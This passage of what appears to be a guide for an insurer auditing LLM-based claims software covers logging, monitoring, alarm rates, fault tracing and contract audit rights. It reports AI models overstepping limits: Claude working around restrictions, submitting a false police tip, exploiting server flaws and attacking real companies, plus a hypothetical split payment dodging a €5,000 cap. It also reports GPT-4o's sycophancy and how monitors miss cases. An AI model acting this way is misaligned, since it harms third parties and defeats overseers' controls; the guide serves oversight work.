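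In 2021 Andrew Wong and other researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent check of the first model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They compared the model's scores for 38,455 hospital stays, from December 2018 to October 2019, with what later happened to the patients, who developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

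At the hospital's alarm threshold, the model flagged 18% of all stays and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

The researchers needed only the scores and the patient records. Their study appeared about three years after the model's release. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that results at other hospitals varied widely, from 0.47 to 0.83, so a good result at one hospital was weak evidence of a good result at another.

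One possible reason for the poor results is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the model was partly repeating the doctor's judgment.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can fine-tune on their own data. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The hospitals based their alarms on the new version but kept the old one running silently, so the researchers could compare both on the same patients. The new version scored higher at every site, with a range of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

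The new version still raised many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version. The right threshold also depended on the hospital. It was a score of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare, so a hospital that copied another's setting could have missed many cases or received far too many alarms.

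In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 health care organizations were still using the first version.

### An outcome audit of the claims software

The insurer has to choose carefully which outcome to measure, or it could repeat the risk score's mistake. Suppose it counts appeals and treats a claim without one as fairly settled. Claimants who write hesitantly probably appeal less often. If the software underpays them for that reason, their claims will appear to be among the most fairly settled.

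The final payment is also a poor measure, because the claims handler saw the recommendation before deciding. If handlers accept most recommendations, the payment will match the recommended amount even when both are too low.

It is better to measure outcomes that don't depend on the recommendation, such as the final repair bill or an independent assessor's estimate. The insurer can draw 200 settled claims a month at random and have a second handler assess them without seeing the software's recommendations. It can then group the claims as Obermeyer and colleagues grouped patients. If repairs with a recommended payment of €4,000 cost €4,100 in new buildings and €5,200 in old ones, the software is underestimating damage in old buildings.

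The insurer can also ask the supplier to keep the previous version running silently for a few weeks after an update, as the hospitals did with the old sepsis model. Both versions would process the same real claims, so any difference in their outputs would be due to the update.

Outcome audits are slow because a repair bill may take two months to arrive and an ombudsman's decision may take a year. By then, the supplier may have changed the model several times. To get earlier warning, the insurer has to monitor the software's outputs and actions as they happen.

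### What to log

For each claim, the insurer should save:

- every document the software received, in the exact version it received;
- the summary and recommended amount as the handler saw them;
- the time, including the time zone;
- the product version, and the model name and request number if the product displays them;
- the handler's decision and, later, any appeal, correction or final bill.

Logging the exact time is useful because providers publish the dates of their faults. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public notice for Claude's 2025 hosting bugs, has updates timed to the minute. An insurer with its own timed log can check which claims the software handled while a fault was active.

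The insurer should keep each log entry at least until the outcome is known. It can't rely on the host to keep a copy, because AWS retains nothing for Opus 4.8.

Someone also has to check that the log is recording. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant for internal use switched off both the safety filters and the logging on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The insurer can catch a gap in logging by comparing the daily number of log entries with the number of claims.

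Even a complete log kept by the insurer will lack the system prompt, the documents that the product looked up, and the model's full written reasoning. The insurer will see that the software recommended €2,000, and perhaps a plausible explanation, but not the steps that led to that amount. The supplier can save the system prompt and the documents, but not the full reasoning of a Claude model.

### Repeated inputs and human review

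The insurer can also use its private test claims from acceptance day for monitoring, but a monthly run can miss a short fault. OpenAI's faulty GPT-4o update of April 2025 was in use for about five days, so a test on a random day that month would have had about a one in six chance of falling within that period. The insurer could therefore run five of the claims every day and the whole set every month.

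Repeated inputs are also poor at finding faults that affect few requests. At its peak, one of Anthropic's 2025 hosting bugs affected 0.18% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 on AWS. At that rate, an insurer with about 550 claims a day would have about one affected claim a day, and five daily test claims would almost certainly miss the fault.

People should also review a sample of real claims. Part of the sample has to be random, because the insurer can estimate how often the software goes wrong only from a random sample. If reviewers check 40 random claims a week and find no fault in a year, the upper bound on the fault rate is about 0.14% by the rule of three. The rest of the sample can come from more suspicious claims, such as those where the recommended amount is far below the invoice total. The insurer should record the two parts separately.

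Reviewers get tired and miss errors. To measure how often, a manager can mix in 40 claims with deliberately wrong recommendations. If the reviewers catch only 30 of these errors, the bound rises to about 0.19%.

### Records of an agent's actions

If the model can use tools, the insurer needs a record of its tool calls as well as its answers. The record should include which functions the model called, the values it passed, what each function returned, and who approved each call. It should also include refused and failed calls.

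The record of an action should come from the system that carries it out. If the model starts a payment, the insurer's payment system should log it, because the model's own summary could leave it out. The insurer can then match every payment to a claim and an approval.

Failed calls are important because of a habit that Anthropic calls persistence. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), when Claude can't complete a task as given, it sometimes works around the restriction instead of stopping. In the claims software, the model might try to open a payment of €6,000, hit the €5,000 limit, and then open two payments of €3,000. Each would look normal on its own, but a rule that flags any successful call soon after a refused one on the same claim would catch them.

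### How many alarms to expect

An automatic monitor can check every claim. It may be a set of simple rules or another language model that reads the file and the recommendation. Suppose 100 of the insurer's 200,000 claims a year are bad, and the monitor catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It then raises 90 real alarms and 1,999 false ones, so about one alarm in 23 is real.

Checking all 2,089 alarms at 15 minutes each takes about 520 hours a year, roughly a third of one employee's time. The greater danger is that the employee stops reading alarms closely after 20 false ones in a row.

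A second, more thorough check of the flagged claims can remove most of the false alarms. If it keeps 90% of the real alarms and 5% of the false ones, 81 real and about 100 false alarms remain, so nearly half are real. However, the second check also wrongly dismisses nine real alarms. These figures assume that the two checks make different mistakes, which is less likely if both use the same language model.

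Sorting the alarms by type of claim can reveal a pattern that no single alarm would. Suppose 2,000 of the claims come from houseboats, and 70 of the 100 bad claims are among them. If the alarms were spread evenly, about 21 would be on houseboat claims. The monitor would instead raise about 82 on them, four times as many. The insurer could notice this within months without being sure about any one claim.

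Measuring how many bad claims the monitor misses is harder. In this example it misses ten, among almost 198,000 unflagged claims. A random sample of 2,000 unflagged claims would include at least one of the ten only about 10% of the time. The insurer can instead run altered claims that are known to be bad through the monitor and count how many it flags, though this tests only the kinds of fault that someone has thought of.

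### Anthropic's search for unintended actions

Model developers also find such cases late, even though they have far better access than the insurer. On October 9, 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described four kinds of behavior on real websites and servers. Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its web tool. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal.

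The sensitive form belonged to the Philadelphia police. On July 18 the company had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page listed an unsolved murder, and Claude submitted the form, indicating that it might have information. The police learned of this 81 days later, on October 7, when Anthropic told them, Fortune reports. They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* (2026).

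Anthropic had a transcript of the run from the start but had not yet searched the right transcripts. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that a review begun in July first focused on cybersecurity tests. Anthropic later widened it to other runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and looked for severe incidents before milder ones. Rijo notes that the report doesn't give the number of incidents or the share of runs affected, so outsiders can't estimate how common the behavior was. Anthropic has switched off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that its new monitoring tools work reliably.

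An earlier search had a similar gap. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them. The scan missed a set of transcripts from test runs that also had internet access, and these contained the fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found them only in August, while preparing material for the outside evaluator METR.

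Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. A simple scan selected 9.2 million transcripts (less than 2%) with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. Finding known cases again is a useful check on any monitor, although four cases are too few to measure how many it misses.

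Claude did not try to hide what it had done in any of these four incidents, and the search still took months. A model that concealed its actions would presumably be harder to catch. The insurer has one advantage over Anthropic, which has to search millions of varied tasks. The claims software does one job, so a call to an unfamiliar web address stands out.

### Tracing a fault to a layer

Once the insurer has confirmed a fault, it needs to know where in the product the fault arises, because this determines who can fix it. The basic method is to repeat the request while changing only one layer.

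| Layer | Typical signs | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's prompt | Many unrelated claims change at the same moment | Run saved requests with the old and the new prompt |
| Retrieved documents | Only claims that use a certain document are affected | Remove or replace the document |
| Model update | The change coincides with a new version, and other customers notice it too | Run saved requests on both versions |
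| Hosting error | The same claim goes well once and badly the next time | Send the requests to another host of the same model |
| Fine-tuning | Only the fine-tuned model is affected | Send the same inputs to its base model |
| The model itself | The fault remains with a plain prompt and at other hosts | Ask the model directly, without the product |

The supplier has to run most of these tests, because only it has the full requests. The insurer can run the last one through its own account with Anthropic. It can also test the documents layer if it maintains the policy documents itself.

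One run of each version is not enough because a model's answers vary. If the fault appears in 30% of runs with the new prompt and 5% with the old one, the supplier needs about 33 runs of each for an 80% chance of confirming the difference.

Dates help the insurer decide where to begin. If the results of the daily test claims changed on a Tuesday, the insurer can ask the supplier what it changed that day and check the host's and developer's notices. A matching date is only a lead, because several companies may have changed something in the same week.

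### Documented faults in different layers

On May 14, 2025, the chatbot Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. The sudden start and the single recurring topic both suggested a change to its system prompt, but only its developer, xAI, could confirm this. The next day, xAI said that someone had changed the prompt without authorization at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, bypassing its usual review. The new text told Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. xAI also began to publish Grok's prompts, but outsiders have only its account of what happened.

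A fault can come from the combination of a prompt and the text a model retrieves. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic and other extremist content. xAI blamed a software update that had restored old instructions for about 16 hours, including one to reflect the tone of the posts Grok was answering. Some of those posts were extremist. Testing the prompt only with harmless posts might not have revealed the fault.

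On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to several training changes that had each looked beneficial. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. The update did well on the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

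OpenAI first changed the system prompt, late on Sunday, April 27, which quickly reduced much of the harm. It began to restore the previous model the next day. A supplier could easily misread such a sequence, because a new prompt can make a fault disappear even if the old prompt didn't cause it.

An outside hacker known as Pliny the Liberator tried to trace the same fault by comparing system prompts. He said he had extracted ChatGPT's prompt during the faulty update and again after the rollback, and he identified differences that could have caused the flattery (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI attributed the fault mainly to training, so at least some of those differences may have been part of the fix.

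**Hosting errors.** Three bugs with different symptoms made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third sometimes dropped the most likely next word, depending on factors such as how many requests the server was processing together.

Comparing hosts would have helped to distinguish these bugs from a fault in the model's weights, which should have appeared on every host. The second and third bugs did not affect the other companies that host Claude. The first affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests on Anthropic's own service in the worst hour, but never more than 0.18% on AWS and less than 0.0004% on Google's cloud.

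But a few complaints could easily be misleading, because follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so one user might get many bad answers while a colleague got none. Anthropic also limits its engineers' access to customers' conversations for privacy reasons, which kept them from examining many of the bad answers. Users' reports with specific examples helped isolate the causes. An insurer can therefore help its supplier more by sending ten dated examples than by complaining that the software has become worse.

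The cybersecurity incidents had more than one cause. The test environment was misconfigured, so Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access while its tools reached real companies. To test whether this false information fully explained the attacks, researchers edited a saved transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, although it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. The misconfiguration explains how the model reached those systems, but the model was also partly at fault.

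### What to save and whom to tell

If the software may be harming claimants, the insurer should first stop relying on the affected recommendations and switch off any automatic payments. It should then collect evidence quickly, because a repair can destroy that evidence. For example, OpenAI's rollback took about 24 hours, after which nobody outside the company could query the faulty version in ChatGPT.

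On the first day, the insurer should:

1. Export the affected claims with their original documents, the displayed answers and the exact times.
2. Run several of them again through the test account, about 30 times each, along with the private test claims.
3. Ask the supplier in writing to save the full requests, the current system prompt, the retrieved documents, any summaries of the model's reasoning and the host's request numbers.
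4. Ask the supplier to have the host preserve its logs before they expire.
5. List every other claim that the same version has handled, so that someone can reassess them later.

Fault reports should go to the supplier first, since it can compare the product's layers and has the contract with the host. The supplier can also pass the examples to the model developer, which may have similar reports from other customers. A contract may set deadlines for these reports. Each fault report should describe what the software did, how often and since when, but should not assign a cause until someone has tested it.

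The insurer's claims handlers need to know about the fault the same day, because they are still reading the recommendations. Claimants who received too little should get a corrected decision, even if nobody has found the cause yet. If the fault exposed personal data, the insurer normally has 72 hours under European Union law to notify the data protection authority. The insurer may also have to inform its insurance supervisor if the fault counts as a major technology incident.

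## Audit rights, supplier contracts and outside evaluators

The insurer can't run many checks on the claims software without the supplier's cooperation, such as uploading 1,000 test claims, reading an old system prompt or querying the invoice reader directly. The supplier has a reason to agree while it still hopes for the sale, but a year later it may charge for the same request or refuse it. Before signing, the insurer should therefore decide which tests it wants to run and ask for clauses that allow them.

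### Clauses that follow from the tests

A clause that grants only "the right to audit" may achieve little, because an auditor could visit the supplier's office and read its security policies without running any claims through the software. For paired tests, the insurer needs a test account that uses the same models, prompts and documents as the live product but can't trigger real payments. The insurer also needs bulk upload and permission to submit claims designed to provoke bad conduct.

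| Clause | What it lets the insurer find | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of models and hosts, for example in an AI bill of materials | Which models, fallbacks and hosts the product uses, and so which published research applies | How the models behave, and anything the supplier doesn't know |
| Notice before a model changes | When to repeat the baseline and the paired tests | Changes that nobody reports to the supplier, or that it considers too small to mention |
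| Test environment | Unequal treatment of paired claims, and changes since acceptance day | Behavior with a trigger that nobody thinks to test |
| Logs | Which claims a faulty version handled, and the prompt and documents behind an answer | Reasoning that the developer withholds, and records that the host never kept |
| Incident notice | Faults that the supplier or its other customers have noticed | Faults that nobody has noticed |
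| Inspection | Whether the supplier's systems match its statements, and how the invoice reader behaves when an auditor queries it directly | The weights of Claude Opus 4.8, which the supplier doesn't have |
| Flow-down | The same information from the supplier's own suppliers | Companies that refuse the terms or have no contract with the supplier |

The insurer can also use its tests to work out how much notice and capacity it needs. Suppose that before every update it wants to run five paired tests of 500 pairs each and submit each of the 30 baseline claims ten times. Typing in those 5,300 submissions at three minutes each would take 265 hours, which would occupy about three employees full-time for a 15-day notice period. With bulk upload, the insurer could spend most of the 15 days reading the results.

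Even 30 days is too short for an outcome audit, because the insurer has to wait for the repair bills. The insurer can ask the supplier to keep the old version available for a few months after each update. The contract should also state what happens if a test goes badly, for instance that the insurer may stay on the old version or leave without a penalty. Otherwise the insurer might discover a fault and still have to accept the update.

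### What EU law already requires

The EU's AI Act gives the insurer little direct access. Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them, report serious incidents, and keep automatic logs for at least six months if they control those logs. The access under Article 25(4), however, goes to the system's supplier. The supplier must have a written agreement with the companies whose models or components it uses, setting out the information and technical access it needs to comply with the act.

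Both articles were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027, for the high-risk uses listed in the act's Annex III, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as lifts. Annex III includes software that screens job applicants. The only insurance uses it lists are risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, so software that handles home insurance claims probably falls outside both articles.

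Article 53(1)(b) requires developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on those models enough documentation to understand their capabilities and limitations. It has applied since August 2, 2025, though developers have until August 2027 for models that were already on the market. The required minimum is mostly technical, such as the model's architecture, input formats and acceptable uses, along with information about its training data, but it doesn't include tests for deception. The developer owes this documentation to the supplier, so the insurer needs a clause that makes the supplier pass it on, as far as confidentiality allows.

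For an EU insurer, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is more useful. It has applied to most banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 17, 2025. If a supplier's software supports a "critical or important function", Article 30 requires the contract to give the firm, its appointed auditor and its supervisor unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit. The insurer decides which functions are critical or important, and claims handling would probably qualify, because an insurer can't do its job without it. Supplementary rules from 2025 extend the audit rights to important subcontractors.

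DORA is mainly about outages and cyberattacks, and it doesn't mention language models. A supplier could argue that an audit means only inspecting its servers and documents, so the insurer should have the contract define audits to include sending test claims. Article 30 lets the parties agree on other forms of assurance where an audit would affect other customers' rights. A cloud company may use this to offer a certificate instead of an inspection.

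The EU's model contractual clauses for buying AI, last updated in March 2025, deal with AI more directly. Experts wrote them for public bodies, with one version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for the rest. They include a right to audit the supplier. They cover only matters specific to AI, so a buyer has to attach them to an ordinary contract that settles payment and liability. The clauses are voluntary, so although a private insurer can copy them, its supplier doesn't have to accept them.

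### The US government's standard clause

In 2026 the US General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts that many federal agencies use, wrote a standard clause for buying AI, GSAR 552.239-7001. It circulated a first draft in January, according to Holland & Knight (2026), and another in March. The drafts and the comments on them are a rare public record of what a very large customer asked for and what its suppliers resisted.

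The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have provided much of what the insurer needs. The draft required contractors to disclose every AI system they used for a contract within 30 days of winning it, and to give 30 days' notice before materially changing that list or adding a new AI provider. If a product switched between models, the agency had to be able to see which one it used and why. The agency could also run its own automated tests at any time on the system "as deployed and configured for government users", with tools the contractor had to provide.

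That wording lets an agency test the deployed system, including the supplier's prompt, documents and settings as well as the model. This avoids a limitation of most published tests.

On June 17 GSA published a revised draft, and its *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) invited comments until August 3. The new draft allowed 120 days from the start of work to disclose the models, unless the contract set another date, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data*. GSA also asked whether the clause dealt adequately with foreign owners who might covertly change a model, and so affect the government's decisions, while the contractor stayed the same. The insurer faces a similar problem even without a foreign owner, because the model behind the product can change while its contract partner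 stays the same.

### The exemption for embedded models

The June draft explicitly exempted any language model built into a "common commercial product", and gave word processors and map navigation as examples. Jenner & Block, a law firm, pointed out that the March draft had already excluded such products by relying on an older legal definition of an AI system. The June draft also added an exemption for language model functions that are incidental to the main purpose of a purchase.

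An exempt product is not subject to disclosure, change notice or testing requirements. An agency knows it is getting a model when it buys a chatbot, but it may not know when a routine update adds a summary feature to its document software. The exemption would remove the clause that required someone to tell it.

Suppliers wanted a wider exemption. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement argued in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that GSA had not defined "common", which left it unclear whether business software with an AI assistant qualified. It also objected to the word "embedded", because many products send requests to a model hosted elsewhere and, in the Coalition's view, carry the same risk as products with a model built in.

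*Business Software Alliance Comments on the General Services Administration’s Request for Comment* (2026) proposed exempting models in any commercial product or service, including cloud services. BSA, which represents business software companies including Microsoft, Salesforce and OpenAI, gave the example of a work management platform whose customers can switch off the AI features and still get what they bought the platform for. BSA also argued that companies that only build on a model can't meet requirements that depend on things only the model's developer controls, and that agencies would lose access to good products if the clause imposed those requirements.

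The argument about switching the feature off is strong when the customer actually does so. The argument about equal risk is a weaker case for exemption because it equally supports covering both kinds of product. How common a product is is also a poor guide to the decisions it affects. For example, a word processor may summarize the file an official uses to decide on a disability benefit.

Under the June draft, a lawyer could argue either way about whether the claims software, which is sold only to insurers, is a "common" product. The software would be exempt under BSA's wording, even though its model recommends how much to pay each claimant.

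### The final version and its limits

GSA issued the final clause at the end of September as a class deviation, a policy that applies before formal rulemaking. The clause became mandatory for new contracts on October 19. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that officials can also add it to existing contracts. GSA plans a formal rulemaking with another round of comments but has not set dates.

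GSA did not adopt the wider exemption, and the clause now expressly covers document and productivity tools that use a language model. According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), it applies to these and similar products when the language model is a "material feature" and receives or produces government data. It does not apply if the agency neither requires nor uses the model's functions and those functions process no government data, which largely addresses BSA's point about switching features off. If an agency bought the claims software, the clause would almost certainly apply.

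On other points GSA gave way:

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded models | Left out if the product is common | Exempt if the product is common or the function incidental | Covered if the model is a material feature and handles government data |
| The agency's own tests | Contractor must provide the tools | Contractor must provide the tools | Contractor must make best efforts to provide them |
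| Companies further up the chain | Contractor is responsible for their compliance | Contractor must exercise due diligence and pass duties on according to each company's role | Contractor must make best efforts at due diligence and pass duties on to subcontractors that handle government data |

Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends that private buyers copy parts of the final clause. Under that clause, before replacing a model, the contractor must make reasonable efforts to give the agency access to both the old and new models for at least 30 days, or 15 for a minor version. Zava suggests running the same cases through both models during this period. Zava also suggests trying the testing route during the pilot, because a demonstration on a separate copy of the model reveals little about the service staff will use.

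However, another company often decides when to withdraw a model. The contractor then only has to tell the agency within five business days of learning of the decision and make best efforts to provide the successor once it is available. Zava gives a current example. On September 30 Anthropic announced that it would retire one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, 61 days later. A supplier that took three weeks to adapt its product to the new model would have left its customers less than six weeks for their own tests.

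The contractor must also report any material change that makes the model's answers less truthful, increases its bias or weakens its safeguards, within seven days of identifying the change. It need not give advance notice. A supplier that noticed on the first day that OpenAI's GPT-4o update made the model flatter users could have met this deadline by reporting it after OpenAI withdrew the update, about five days later. A 24-hour deadline for serious faults would be much better for the insurer, even if the first report contained little detail.

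For products that act in several steps, the contractor must provide a summary of the recorded steps, including which model handled a request and which sources it used. According to the clause, this summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". It can still show that a fallback model wrote a recommendation, or that the product retrieved the wrong policy.

The right to test is also controversial. The government may test for "unsolicited ideological content", and Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that nobody can tell what the phrase means. In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), she worries that officials could use it to reject companies whose models' content they dislike. The Center for Democracy & Technology nevertheless considers the final clause a significant improvement on the drafts. A private buyer can avoid the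 dispute by listing the faults it will test for. By early December the clause had been mandatory for less than seven weeks, which is too short to know whether agencies will use their right to test or whether the tests will find anything.

### When the model developer is not a party

The insurer's contract binds only its supplier. A flow-down clause is supposed to extend the duties to companies further up the chain, but BSA says that in practice these clauses are "flow ups", in which a small customer tries to impose terms on a much larger company. Developers usually offer a supplier one set of terms for all its business and don't negotiate new terms for each of the supplier's customers. A supplier that has downloaded an open-weight model may have no contact with the developer. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, also called the flow-down duties for developers of open-weight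 models unworkable.

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement added that a contractor may promise information it can't get, because developers don't share their training data or internal workings with customers. It wanted contractors to be free of liability when a developer refuses to cooperate. This would be fair to a supplier that had tried to get the information, but it would leave the customer with neither the information nor a remedy. The insurer could accept such an exception if the supplier shows the request it sent and the answer it received, so that the insurer at least knows which information is missing.

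Even a cooperative supplier may not know where its model came from. BSA points out that developers routinely fine-tune open models, distill them (train a smaller model to imitate a larger one) and relabel the results, and that the documentation often no longer records the origin. BSA used this to argue against rules on foreign models, but it also means that a supplier can answer a disclosure clause honestly and still give incomplete information.

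Nvidia argued in its comments to GSA that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and the final clause moved in that direction. This approach works well for protecting data but less well for detecting misaligned behavior, because the company that handles the data may know little about the model. In the insurer's case, the rule would bind AWS, which processes the claims. Anthropic trained the model and has studied it most closely, but it may never receive a claim, so it is debatable whether the rule would bind it too.

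### License terms that limit testing

Standard software terms often forbid customers from reverse engineering a product, accessing it with automated tools or publishing test results. The insurer's planned tests could break all three rules. Searching the installed files might count as reverse engineering, a program that submits 1,000 paired claims is an automated tool, and sharing the results with other insurers might count as publishing them.

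Testing can also break the developer's terms. One of LLMmap's fingerprinting queries is a harmful request, and a developer that sees such requests could suspend the supplier's account, which would stop the software working for all the supplier's customers. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argues that the risk of suspension or legal action discourages good-faith safety research, and that developers should promise to protect researchers from both.

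Under the EU's Software Directive of 2009, anyone entitled to use a copy of a program may observe, study and test how it works while running it normally, and a contract can't take this right away. The insurer could rely on this right to test software installed on its own computers. It is less clear whether the right covers software that runs on the supplier's servers, because the insurer has no copy of it.

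A short permission to test, written into the contract, is safer than relying on a legal argument. It can allow automated test claims up to an agreed monthly limit and let the insurer share the results with its supervisor, an outside evaluator and the model developer. The supplier should confirm that its own agreement with the host allows such tests. GSA's final clause overrides conflicting terms of service and terms that users accept with a click, but it can't change what the contractor has agreed with a developer.

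### Bargaining power and skill

There seems to be no public count of how often contracts for AI products grant audit rights. The comments on GSA's drafts suggest that rights to test the model are uncommon. BSA told GSA that many suppliers of advanced AI software can't currently let a customer run automated tests. BSA opposed the requirement to allow such tests, so it had a reason to stress the difficulty, but its members would know what their products can do.

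GSA has more bargaining power than almost any other customer. Baker Botts describes the March terms as "take-it-or-leave-it", because companies on GSA's main purchasing list would have had 60 days to accept them or be removed from the list. Even so, GSA reduced several firm duties to "best efforts", so a medium-sized insurer should expect weaker terms than GSA's.

The insurer has an argument for audit rights that most private customers lack. If it treats claims handling as a critical function, DORA bars it from signing a contract without them, and the same rule applies to every other EU insurer the supplier wants to sell to. The insurer can also start by asking for things that take the supplier little effort to provide, such as a test account, saved copies of old system prompts, and permission to test. Several insurers that use the same software could make these requests together and share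 the cost of one evaluator.

Auditors need the skills to make use of their access. DORA requires financial firms to check that their auditors have the right skills when a service is technically complex. An auditor who normally reviews passwords and backups may never have designed a paired test or used the raw-text tools from AuditBench. Even the AI investigator in that study often failed to use the right tools when it had them. Before hiring an auditor, the insurer can plant a known fault in some altered test claims and see whether the auditor finds it.

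### What certificates cover

A supplier may offer a certificate or an audit report instead of access. Two common examples are certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organization, and a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an auditor describes whether a company's controls worked over several months. Either can give the insurer some confidence that the supplier approves changes properly and keeps its logs. But the auditor examines the company's procedures rather than the model's answers, so neither document shows whether Claude Opus 4.8 misleads claims handlers.

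BSA wanted GSA to accept such reports as sufficient evidence about companies further up the chain, unless the contractor actually knew of a violation. Otherwise, it argued, contractors would be liable for failures they could not reasonably have detected. But a contractor would then be safest if it never looked for violations, which is a poor incentive because people rarely discover misaligned behavior unless they search for it. The insurer can accept certificates as evidence about security and record-keeping and still insist on its own test account.

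### Evaluators inside the developers

The people best placed to find misaligned behavior in Claude Opus 4.8 work at Anthropic or have its permission to inspect the model's internals. Large developers publish some of their findings in system cards, which can include white-box results that no customer could obtain, such as signs that a model recognized a test. But the developer chooses what to test and what to publish. When cheema criticized Anthropic for not estimating how much test awareness had changed its results, outsiders could not make that estimate themselves.

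When outside evaluators have deeper access, readers depend less on the developer's own account. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from the nonprofit METR roughly the same access as its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing a report, though it can insist on narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators see less and have less freedom to publish.

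A month later OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each group works on an agreed range of questions and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask a group to delay publication. This matters to deployers because a supplier may already have built the model into its product by the time the findings appear.

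These arrangements are too new to have much of a record, but outside scrutiny has helped in one case. Anthropic found the fourth of its cybersecurity incidents only because it was preparing material for METR. The insurer benefits from such work without having to negotiate for it. However, evaluators probably focus on severe risks such as sabotage, and are unlikely to check whether a model underpays water damage claims.

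### What carries over to the supplier's product

A problem found in a model is a better guide to the supplier's product than a clean result. If the host serves the same weights, Claude Opus 4.8's bias toward Anthropic could also appear in the claims software, so the insurer knows to test for it. If a system card reports that the developer found no bias of a certain kind, the supplier's product could still show that bias, because the developer tested the model with different prompts and tools from the supplier's.

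The supplier's system prompt alone can change a test's result. Neumann and colleagues' results suggest that a claims product that puts the claimant's details in the system prompt could show a bias that the developer's tests missed. Settings also matter, and may explain why Gemini-2.5-flash did so much worse when accessed through three resellers than through Google.

Tools add risks that a test of conversations can't reveal. An evaluator may find that a model sometimes works around restrictions, but only a test with a copy of the insurer's payment function can show whether the model would split a payment to stay under a limit. The contract could require the supplier to rerun the developer's published tests with the product's own prompt and tools before each major update.

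Fine-tuning weakens the connection most, since findings about a base model may no longer hold after further training. The supplier is in effect the developer of the invoice reader's model. It holds the weights, the training data and its own test records, so it could give an outside evaluator the kind of access that only Anthropic can grant for Claude.
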